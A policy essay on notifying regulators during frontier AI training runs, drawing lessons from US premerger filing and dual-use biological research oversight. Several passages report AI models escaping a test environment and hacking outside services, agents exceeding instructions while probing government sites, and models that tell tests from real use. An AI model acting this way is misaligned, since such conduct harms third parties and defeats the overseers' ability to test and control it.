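# Notifying regulators while a frontier AI model is being trained: what makes the information useful

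## What notification during training is, and when a filing is useful

In-progress notification is a filing in which an AI developer tells a regulator about a very large training run that it has planned but not finished. A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. The duty would apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Only a few companies can pay for such runs, each run lasts months, and a model can cause harm before its public release, so several governments have considered asking for notice during training. Other industries have had similar duties for decades. Companies notify competition authorities before large mergers, and banks report suspicious transactions. Whether a filing is useful depends on what the regulator can learn from it and can still do in response.

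### How developers make a frontier model

Work on a model begins well before the final training run. The developer runs experiments of various sizes to test ideas, generates synthetic data (training material written by software) and trains some models that it never releases. The final run, which produces the named model, is the last step. Denain and Wu (2026) base the finding in their title, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, on evidence that emerged around the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. By the time the final run starts, the developer has chosen a dataset, a cluster of chips and a rough schedule.

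Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of the run itself. The model predicts text or other data across billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects its errors by adjusting the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and most other techniques as ways of harnessing the resulting intelligence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

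Post-training turns the result into a model that follows instructions and carries out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct piece of mathematics. Developers alternate between training and testing at this stage until the model meets their specification, so the two are not clearly separate. They can test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, though how much they can learn about the finished model from an early copy varies from stage to stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes taking such copies, which it calls snapshots, at various points, and reports some problematic actions by early versions.

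Developers often use the model internally next, before any outsider has it. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs of very strong capability and was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. It had not done this for any previous model. Staff got that version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on April 7, and even then offered the model only to selected partners. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, with little outside oversight.

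The research group Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer that started later would have better chips and algorithms. On the current trend, training runs will reach that limit around 2027, with an uncertainty range of 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI separately notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. In December 2025, OpenAI executives said that they had been building GPT-5.2 for many months and that test customers had used it for several weeks (Fortune, 2025).

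For a more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, the tracking page *GPT 6* says work began around January 2026, pretraining ended around July and the first release was on September 3. These are an outsider's estimates, and the page's dates for a pause in the work do not match OpenAI's own account, so they are accurate to within a month or two at best. They suggest about eight months from start to release. A regulator that needed three months to answer a filing would take more than a third of that time.

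### Measuring a training run

The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in enormous numbers during training. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and achieving 40% of that in practice, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over a 90-day training run, it would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, passing 10^26 on the 29th day. The developer can calculate this before training starts, which is much of the appeal of using compute as a basis for law.

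A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the 2023 US executive order on AI required reporting for models above 10^26 FLOP, until the order's reversal in January 2025. Legislators would presumably prefer to regulate by what a model can do, but Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after deployment, by which time someone may have misused or stolen it. Compute therefore serves as a stand-in for capability and risk. A threshold also spares smaller developers, since training runs below it carry no duty.

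Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs go from a tenth of a fixed threshold to the threshold in about 17 months. Training compute can also fall from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because competitors put it under time pressure and it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A law that counts only the final run also misses the compute used in earlier experiments.

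### How notification differs from other duties

A plain notification requires the developer to tell the regulator something, but not to wait for an answer. Under a licence, the run may not start until the regulator has given permission. Belfield sees a possible path from notification to licensing. Governments would first require notice of planned runs, later a risk assessment, and in time perhaps advance approval, which they already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. In an intermediate form, the developer files and then must observe a set waiting period before going ahead. If the regulator does not respond in that time, its silence counts as consent.

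An in-progress notification is due even if every test has gone well, unlike an incident report, which is due because something has gone wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company warned the government agencies concerned. The information was valuable, but it reached them after the event.

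Many developers also publish a safety framework, a document describing how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Because a framework states general policy, a regulator who reads it may not learn that a particular training run has begun, which cluster it is on, or when it should end.

A pre-release test examines a finished model. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed, at the Trump administration's request, to give its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). A government that steps in at this point can still influence who gets the model, but not how the developer trained it, and the developer may already have been using it internally for weeks.

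### What a regulator could do with early notice

The most modest use of notification is scheduling. Government testing bodies have few staff, and Belfield (2025) points out in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* that they can reserve people for a model if they know when its training will end. This might also shorten the developer's wait for testing. National cyber agencies could use the same notice to help protect the cluster from sabotage and the weights from theft. Their help matters most before any theft, while the developer is moving very large files around a new data centre.

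A filing can also prompt the regulator to question the developer. Belfield suggests comparing the developer's planned compute, dataset size and training time with the capabilities it expects, since scaling laws (regularities that link a model's performance to the resources used to train it) imply that these should be roughly in proportion. If a developer planned an unusually large run but predicted an unremarkable model, an official would have good reason to ask why. The regulator could also warn other agencies. Police forces could prepare for new kinds of fraud, and the operators of important software could fix weaknesses before a model that is good at finding them becomes available. Where the law allows, the regulator could order the developer to halt. Most of the other uses require only staff who read the filing and know whom to contact.

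All this assumes that training involves decisions an outsider could inform or influence. The events of summer 2026 are good evidence that it does. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. The incident did not involve a release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also concluded on August 7 that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. If the tracker's release date is right, the first release came 27 days later. In September OpenAI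 paused training for the second time in three months, by Condon's count.

According to the same post, OpenAI's new monitoring rules call for its teams to stop an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. An outside regulator cannot help with that decision, because no government office will receive, read and answer a filing in that time. Notification suits slower decisions, such as whether a large run should start or resume, and which tests a model must pass before staff may use it.

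### When a filing is useful

A filing is useful if it could change a decision in time. The content has to be accurate, and somebody has to read it. The information also has to be "decision-relevant" (able to change what that person would otherwise do), the person has to have some action available, and the action has to come before the harm. A filing that fails any of these conditions is only a formality, even if the developer prepared it carefully.

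A small calculation makes the point concrete. Every figure in it is invented. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a filing reveals a fault in a training run, for instance a gap in the security around the model. Suppose that acting on this information has a 50% chance of averting a loss of $50 million. The expected gain is

0.02 × 0.50 × $50,000,000 = $500,000.

If preparing and reading the filing costs $200,000, the requirement is worth having, because its expected benefit exceeds that cost by $300,000. The requirement would break even if the chance of finding a fault were 0.8%.

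If the fault can do damage only during training, and nobody reads the filing until training is over, the chance of averting the loss drops from 50% to zero, and so does the gain. Most of the cost remains, because the developer still has to write the filing. More generally, the $500,000 gain has to be multiplied by the probability that a competent person reads the filing in time. With these figures, that probability must exceed 40% for the duty's expected benefit to exceed its cost. If the probability were only 20%, a better form would make the duty worthwhile only if it more than doubled the chance of revealing a fault or of averting the loss.

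The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would reduce the value of filings, and the duty's effect on developers, which could increase it. If 1% of filings led the regulator to hold up a sound training run, at a cost of $30 million each time, the expected cost would be $300,000 per filing, enough to eliminate the surplus. But a company that must state in advance who will test its model, and for how long, may plan the testing more carefully, and Belfield notes that outsiders could later check whether it kept its word. That benefit might last for a while even if the regulator were inattentive, but it would probably fade once companies noticed that nobody was checking.

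### Too late, or too much paper

People who favour early notice worry mainly that governments find out too late. Belfield writes that, until recently, states had no warning that a company was training a powerful new model and would first hear of it from the company's announcement. Governments in that position can only react, and they may overreact. Waiting for the finished model has also become a weaker safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment. Companies also increasingly use models internally before releasing them, so a government that relies on pre-release tests may get unreliable results, and get them too late.

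The opposite worry is that filings will pile up and change nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote to advise the state, raises the possibility of "reporting fatigue" in its discussion of adverse-event reports. Belfield answers part of this objection by arguing that developers already know when, where and how they will train, and that writing this down costs a small fraction of what the run does. But that does little to address the burden on officials, who have to pick out the filing that matters.

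Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI policy as a whole, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. For notification, the dilemma is where to set the threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which concerns a hypothetical government-led effort, recommends that developers report a capability well before it becomes unacceptably risky, and that reporting thresholds stay very conservative while the science of testing is young. Regulators would then hear sooner, but they would also receive many more filings about runs with nothing wrong. Even at the 2% rate in the invented example, an official would read 49 clean filings for every one that revealed a fault.

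## Premerger filing in the United States

Since 1978, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) has required companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the government before completing it. The Act is a good first comparison because the antitrust agencies publish yearly counts of what they did with the filings. Congress also once exempted a large group of deals all at once, which allowed an economist to measure the requirement's effect.

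Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, but for decades companies could close a deal without telling anyone. Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* describes the "midnight mergers" of that period, in which rivals combined quietly, hoping that their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, complained in 1975 that enforcers learned of mergers from the press, and that "if the Wall Street Journal missed one" they might miss it too. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026) reports that supporters of the Act compared undoing a merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet". Even when the government proved that a completed merger was unlawful, courts often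 declined to unwind it.

### From agreement to closing

Once two companies have agreed on a deal, they first check its value. For 2026 the minimum for a filing is $133.9 million, according to the law firm Katten (2026), and for some deals the companies' size also matters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the minimum every year in line with national output. Reportable deals make up roughly 15–20% of US deal activity.

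If the deal is large enough, the buyer and seller usually each complete a form and send it to both the FTC and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ). They must certify that it is accurate. Staff at both agencies read the forms, and if the deal deserves a closer look, the agencies agree on which of them will investigate, a step they call clearance.

Filing starts a waiting period, normally 30 days, during which the companies may not close the deal. The period is 15 days for a cash tender offer, in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, or for a sale out of bankruptcy. If the agencies take no action, the companies may close when the period ends. The agencies can still challenge the merger later, though they rarely do. Companies can ask for early termination, which ends the wait as soon as the agencies are satisfied. The agencies suspended early termination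 in February 2021 and restored it in 2025. From October 2024 to September 2025, companies asked for early termination in 911 transactions and got it in 265, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

If an agency wants to know more, it issues a second request, which demands much more information and many more documents. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. This gives them a reason to answer quickly, because any delay extends their own wait. The two sides can also agree on a longer timetable. For example, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the FTC and a group of states sued on December 2, 2026 to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of its competitor UniFirst, two months after both companies had certified that they had complied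 with their second requests. That is about twice the statutory period, so the companies had presumably agreed to wait. In July 2026 the DOJ introduced a model timing agreement, which Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* describes as part of an effort to concentrate on the key issues early.

To stop a merger before it closes, the agency asks a federal court for a preliminary injunction. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' purchase of JenaValve, which would have combined the only two companies running clinical trials of a particular heart-valve device. The court granted the injunction and the companies abandoned the deal. That year the FTC lost a challenge to a different merger, between two makers of medical-device coatings, although its lawsuit had prompted the buyer to sell part of the overlapping business. Many cases never reach court because the companies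 abandon or restructure the deal once an agency objects.

A company that breaks the filing or waiting rules is liable for up to $53,088 per day, at the 2025 rate. The waiting rule covers more than the formal closing. The oil company EP Energy let its buyers take over significant parts of its daily operations before the deal closed, and the case ended in a $5.6 million penalty. Lawyers call this gun jumping, and it is a violation even if the merger turns out to be lawful.

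The Act also exempts filings from freedom-of-information requests and generally bars the agencies from disclosing them to the public, though the agencies can use the contents in legal proceedings. Companies granted early termination lose some of this secrecy, because the FTC publishes a notice of each grant. Secrecy allows the agencies to demand commercially sensitive material from companies whose deal may never go through. It also makes the regime hard for outsiders to judge, and the yearly counts only partly make up for this.

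### Documents written before anyone files

Part of the form covers plain facts, such as who owns the companies and how their revenues divide among industries. The "Item 4" documents, as lawyers call them, are usually more revealing. These are studies and analyses of the deal that the company's officers or directors have already received. The law firm Wachtell Lipton lists their typical subjects as markets, market shares, competition and synergies (the savings or gains a company expects from combining).

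An executive who wants a board to approve a purchase has good reason to explain frankly what the company will gain. If the gain is the removal of a troublesome competitor, the executive may well admit it in the board paper. Lawyers describing the purchase to the regulator will be more careful. Existing papers are also easy to supply, since the company only has to find and copy them. But companies learn what the agencies will read, and can write accordingly or do something more dishonest.

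The DOJ accused the investment firm KKR of doing worse. Its complaint described KKR as one of the oldest and most sophisticated firms of its kind, with almost five decades under the Act. Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026) summarises allegations about at least 16 deals in 2021 and 2022. KKR allegedly altered documents in eight of them, omitted required documents in ten and made no filing at all in two. Another law firm, Bracewell (2026), reports that the evidence included emails telling staff to revise documents "for HSR purposes" or to keep them from KKR's own antitrust lawyers.

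KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier penalty under the Act. It said it had acted in good faith and in line with industry practice, and that outside law firms would reimburse it in full. The settlement has a court deadline of December 22, 2026. If the allegations are right, people at KKR thought the original documents could change what the agencies did, which is fairly good evidence that this part of the form is decision-relevant. The case also shows how slowly such violations surface, since the DOJ sued in January 2025, three or four years after the deals.

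### What the agencies do with the filings

In fiscal year 2025, companies reported 2,006 transactions. The law allowed a second request in 1,944 of them, a count that excludes duplicates, incomplete filings and some exempt deals. Of those 1,944, one agency or the other received clearance to investigate 189 (9.7%), and the two together issued 41 second requests (2.1%). By Robinson's count, companies reported 2,555 transactions in fiscal 2026, but that total is preliminary, and the final total for 2025 was about 4.5% below the preliminary one.

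| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Share of eligible transactions | Early terminations granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 |

In 2021, the number of reported deals more than doubled, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. At the 2020 rate, there would have been about 104. The additional deals may have been unusually harmless, but it seems at least as likely that the agencies had roughly the same number of investigators as before and could not open twice as many large cases. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, made a similar argument for a waiting period longer than 30 days, saying that Congress had chosen 30 days when filings were fewer and simpler.

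A deal's size only loosely predicts whether it will concern the agencies. Deals worth more than $10 billion get far more attention, and 4 of the 19 in fiscal 2025 led to a second request. Among smaller deals, however, the agencies opened investigations into a larger share of those worth $100–150 million (7 of 61) than of those worth $200–300 million (7 of 195). These numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that deals just below the reporting threshold carry no risk.

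The agencies took enforcement action against 18 mergers in fiscal 2025, and companies had reported 16 of those under the Act. These figures alone don't show why most of the mergers were reported ones. Harmful mergers may be concentrated among large deals, or the agencies may miss the ones that nobody reports.

### Deals that nobody has to report

A change in the law made it possible to tell these explanations apart. In 2001 the minimum size for a reportable deal rose from $15 million to $50 million, after Congress heard complaints that the filing requirement was too costly and covered too many deals. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the many newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. A general boom in mergers, or more lenient enforcement by the agencies, should have affected both groups.

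Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, even though the agencies had lost only the notice and still had full legal power to challenge them. Mergers between competitors, the kind most likely to reduce competition, rose sharply among the exempt deals. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. If this is right, much of the Act's effect had been invisible, because it had deterred companies from proposing some mergers at all.

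Some companies also adjust deals to qualify for the exemption. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found about 40% more deals just below the reporting threshold than they would have expected. The contracts for these deals tended to leave more room to negotiate a lower stated price. AI companies could presumably adjust a training run in a similar way to stay below a compute threshold.

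The 2019 study measured investigations and mergers, so it does not show whether anyone paid more or received worse service. More mergers are not in themselves harmful. Two small competitors may merge to cut costs, and their customers may benefit. The old threshold may also have deterred some harmless deals because the companies' owners did not think they were worth the legal fees and delay.

Wollmann later studied that question in the dialysis industry. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics near their homes. A local market may consist of two clinics worth a few million dollars each, and a merger between them creates a monopoly but falls far below the threshold. Because the government mostly sets the prices, clinics compete for patients on quality, so any harm from lost competition should be visible in patients' health.

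About 4,000 clinics changed hands between 1996 and 2017, and roughly half of these changes were reportable. Wollmann estimated how much each would increase local concentration, using a standard index. The predicted increase is

2 × buyer's market share × target's market share,

with the shares in percent. If two of ten equal competitors merge, the index rises by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. If two of three merge, it rises by about 2,200.

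For reportable acquisitions, the FTC's response followed this measure closely. It almost never intervened when the predicted increase was tiny, but it forced the buyer to give up the clinic in close to 90% of cases when the merger would have left a highly concentrated market. For exempt acquisitions, the rate stayed near zero even when the merger created a monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%.

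After the exempt mergers that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rates fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and hospitalisation rates rose by 4 points, from 64%. Both rates had been stable beforehand, which makes it less likely that the buyers had picked clinics already in decline.

Wollmann then built a model of how patients choose clinics, how clinics choose quality and how the FTC responds, and used it to estimate what would have happened if every dialysis merger had been reportable. The expected benefits were about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and the cost to the government was $10 million. The cost is low partly because companies would not have proposed most of the harmful mergers.

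The $10 million leaves out what companies would have spent on filing. A deliberately high estimate of that spending adds about $245 million. It assumes that each of the roughly 2,000 exempt changes had needed two filings, each taking 105 hours at $583 an hour, the figures implied by the FTC's more recent estimates. The benefits are still more than eight times as large as the costs, although fees and delay would narrow the gap. A more serious doubt is that dialysis may not be typical. Few industries have such small local markets, and few are ones where a decline in quality shortens lives. Wollmann expects benefits to exceed costs in many other industries, but the study covers only dialysis.

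### The longer form

All of this evidence compares filing with not filing. It provides much less information about how long the filing should be, and the agencies ended up in court over that question.

The 1978 form had changed little in over four decades. In 2023 the FTC proposed 34 new categories of information. It argued that the old form no longer suited modern companies, and in particular that it often failed to reveal who would make competitive decisions after a merger, for instance when a private-equity firm was the buyer. The agency also wanted to know about products still in development, and about series of small acquisitions that might add up to a dominant company. After hundreds of comments, the commissioners unanimously adopted a reduced version in October 2024, with about 20 new categories. The FTC estimated that the average time to prepare a filing would rise from 37 hours to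 105. (The 68 hours that the Congressional Research Service gives as the new average is the increase.)

The form took effect on February 10, 2025. Companies reported 213 transactions that month, compared with 139 in February 2024, but only 75 in March, compared with 123 in March 2024. Many had probably hurried to file on the short form. By then the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had sued.

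On February 12, 2026, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the challengers and vacated the FTC's rule, which cancelled it for everyone. The HSR Act allows the FTC to require whatever information is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a merger may break the law. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), Kernodle read this phrase to mean that the benefits of the information must reasonably outweigh its costs, and held that the FTC had not shown that they did.

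The FTC estimated that the new form would cost each party an additional $39,644 on average, or about $139.3 million a year across roughly 3,500 filings, which is the total the court used. The FTC claimed that the form would help it detect more harmful mergers and save staff time. The court observed that in 46 years of using the old form, the FTC had not identified a single illegal merger that the new one would have prevented. It also pointed out that 92% of reported deals lead to no investigation, so every filer would bear a cost to save staff time in at most 8% of cases. Finally, it found that the FTC had not properly considered cheaper alternatives, such as voluntary submissions and better-targeted second requests.

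The FTC appealed. In its *Appellants’ Reply in Support of Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026), it argued that an agency may make a rule to prevent harm before the harm occurs, and that no precedent required it to give an example of a merger it had missed. It said that finding one would mean investigating old deals at great expense, which would create a "practically insurmountable barrier" to updating any form. It considered it sufficient to have documented how mergers had changed since 1978. It added that low-risk deals would need less of the new information than the court supposed, and that $39,644 was about 0.03% of the value of even the smallest reportable deal.

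The 92% figure is a weaker objection to the new form than it seems, because any screening form puts most of its cost on filers who have done nothing wrong, as the old 37-hour form did. The new form would have covered its whole cost by stopping one additional merger a year that would have cost customers $140 million, a small amount compared with the $2.5 trillion in deals that companies reported in fiscal 2025.

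Examples of harmful mergers that the old form missed are bound to be scarce, because nobody investigated those mergers. But the FTC could have looked for them by taking a sample of the deals it had let through, examining what happened to prices afterwards, and checking whether the new questions would have identified the harmful ones. Wollmann's dialysis research does something close to this for exempt deals. If the FTC had done this before 2024, it would have had a much better answer for the judge.

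The new form was required for just over a year, and the published figures do not show whether it helped. Second requests fell from 3.0% of eligible transactions in fiscal 2024 to 2.1% in fiscal 2025. Better information may have let staff clear more deals without a second request, but the share has changed by that much before, and the administration that took office in January 2025 may have had different priorities.

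The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit briefly suspended the ruling on February 19, 2026, while it considered the FTC's request for a longer stay, and refused that request on March 19. The old form came back into use at once, though the FTC still accepts the longer one from companies that prefer it. On March 25, the two agencies asked the public to comment on the longer form. The FTC asked whether the longer form had helped staff spot harmful mergers more efficiently and decide sooner whether to issue a second request. The agencies also asked about "reverse acquihires", in which a company hires another's key employees and licenses its technology without formally buying it. Such deals can fall outside the filing requirement whatever their size.

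The Fifth Circuit then paused the appeal at the FTC's request, which the business groups did not oppose. The pause runs through December 31, 2026, with a progress report due every 60 days, according to MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026). Mondaq (2026) reported that the agencies hoped to propose a new rule by the end of the year, but they do not appear to have published one by early December. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects a proposal to be followed by a public comment period of at least 60 days and further steps, so even if the agencies meet their target, the 1978 form will probably remain the standard well into 2027.

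### What carries over to AI training

The two-stage design would suit in-progress notification well. Every filer supplies a modest amount of information, much of which it already has, and the regulator asks its long questions only in the few cases that warrant them. The secrecy rule could transfer with little change, since an AI developer's plans are at least as sensitive as a merger. The litigation also shows that if a legislature leaves the content of a form to an agency, the agency may have to prove in court that each addition is worth its cost. Congress can avoid this by naming the item in the statute, as it did in 2022 when it required merging companies to report certain foreign subsidies.

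The merger agencies received 3,851 filings in fiscal 2025. An AI regulator might receive a few dozen a year, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs. The lower volume would mostly be an advantage. Officials could read every filing closely, and the complaint that thousands of harmless filers are burdened for the sake of a handful of useful filings would mostly not apply. But officials would have few past cases from which to learn what a bad filing looks like.

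The waiting period would be hard to apply to AI training because it depends on a closing date. A merger does most of its harm after the companies combine, so a pause just before closing lets the agency examine the whole deal before that harm occurs. A training run has no equivalent point. A 30-day wait before training would end before there was a model to examine. A later pause could come too late, since the developer may already be using checkpoints internally, and OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 without being released. Developers can also do more post-training on a finished model. A regulator could require pauses at several points, but each choice would be somewhat arbitrary, and leaving a cluster idle is expensive.

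The Clayton Act also gives merger officials a legal test, which is whether a merger may substantially lessen competition. That test determines which documents are relevant, when a second request makes sense, and what officials must prove in court. There is no comparable test for a training run. An official who read an alarming filing could ask the developer more questions, but would have no settled standard for judging the answers and no obvious case to bring to court if they were inadequate.

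## Federal review of dual-use biological research

Dual-use research is legitimate scientific work whose results could also cause serious harm. A laboratory that alters a bird flu virus to study how it might adapt to mammals may help vaccine makers prepare, but the virus could escape, or someone could repeat the work to make a weapon. In one respect, such research resembles AI training more closely than a merger does, because the danger can arise during the work. The researchers may also not know what they have made until they test it. US officials have therefore had to decide which projects to examine in advance and what scientists must report once the work has started.

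Federal officials have overseen dual-use biological research mostly as funders. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), awarded more than $32 billion to outside researchers in fiscal 2021 and could attach conditions to any of it. Relying on these conditions gave officials a good deal of leverage without new legislation, but it left most privately funded laboratories outside the system.

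### Lists, committees and self-identification

The first government-wide policy dates from 2012, when two teams published experiments showing that a dangerous bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals. It applied to "dual use research of concern", meaning research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious consequences for public health, safety or national security. A companion policy of 2014 set out what universities and other research institutions had to do.

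*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the two policies worked. The researcher first checked whether the project used a pathogen or toxin on a short list. Laboratories already had to register every agent on the list with the government before possessing it. The researcher then checked whether the project involved a listed type of experiment, such as one that might make the agent more harmful or easier to transmit. If both were true, a committee at the researcher's institution assessed the risk and drew up a plan to reduce it, which the agency funding the work had to approve.

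A list is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but it covers only the dangers already on it. Officials told GAO that adding a newly emerged pathogen, such as the COVID-19 virus, to the list of registered agents would impede the response to a pandemic, because clinics and testing laboratories would face new reporting duties and inspections. The law lets HHS waive those duties in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. A newly emerged pathogen might therefore stay off the list while many laboratories were starting to work on it.

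The other weakness was that researchers had to identify their own projects as needing review. A researcher understands the project better than anyone, but also has the strongest reason to say it doesn't need review, because review brings paperwork and delay. Merging companies also decide for themselves whether they need to file, but an official can check the price of a deal afterwards. A researcher has to predict whether an experiment might make a virus more dangerous, and even an honest one can easily get it wrong.

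### The 2017 framework

In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger characteristics. The pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. NIH identified 21 projects or awards that included such experiments. HHS lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens".

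A microbe counted as a potential pandemic pathogen only if it was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded surveillance, vaccine development, and pathogens found in nature.

Officials at the funding agency read each proposal. If they "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, they referred the proposal to a group of specialists from across the department. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

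By September 2022, almost five years later, three proposals had reached this group. All three concerned influenza and came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most such work. Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and the reviewers let them continue. The reviewers judged the third, a new proposal, acceptable with additional safeguards, but according to NIH, the agency funded it only after it was revised to use methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. This is the clearest sign in GAO's account that a referral affected the research.

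Three is far fewer than the 21 projects caught by the pause, though the two rules had different scopes. Such research may be rare. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, told GAO that it had received no requests to fund any. But the department's specialists could review only what a funding agency chose to send them, so neither they nor GAO could tell whether any relevant proposals were missing.

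GAO found the phrase "reasonably anticipated" unclear because the framework did not define it. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials said the criteria were already clear, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. Separately, federal biosecurity advisers thought that a definition limited to "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could miss risky work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

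HHS also would not publish the names or qualifications of its reviewers. It said some staff had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research. GAO accepted this concern but could not judge whether the reviewers had the right expertise, and recommended that HHS release whatever was not sensitive. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with two of GAO's three recommendations.

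### The EcoHealth grant

The framework applied before funding. One NIH grant also required notification during the work if a numerical threshold was reached, and a federal audit later examined in detail how that requirement worked in practice.

The grant went to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studies how diseases pass from wildlife to people. NIAID first awarded it in May 2014 to study the risk that bat coronaviruses posed to humans, and it eventually totaled $3.7 million. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out experiments. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), traces the duty back to May 2016, when NIAID staff, after reading that year's progress report, wrote to EcoHealth that the research might fall under the funding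 pause.

EcoHealth replied that the modified viruses were very unlikely to be dangerous. It offered to immediately stop all experiments with any virus that grew faster than a stated benchmark, and to immediately inform NIAID. In July 2016 NIAID decided that the pause did not apply and made this offer a condition. In 2018 it decided that the new framework did not apply either, but it wrote a version of the condition into the terms for the grant's fifth year. Those terms required EcoHealth to notify two NIAID officials immediately if a virus's growth exceeded the natural strain's by more than one log. Further research might then need review by the department.

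One log is a factor of ten, so the condition applied when

log₁₀(growth of modified virus ÷ growth of parent strain) > 1.

In an invented example, if the parent strain reached 2 million units and the modified virus 30 million, the ratio would be 15 and its logarithm about 1.18, so EcoHealth would have to send a notification. If the modified virus reached only 16 million, the ratio would be 8 and the logarithm about 0.90, and EcoHealth would not have to report anything.

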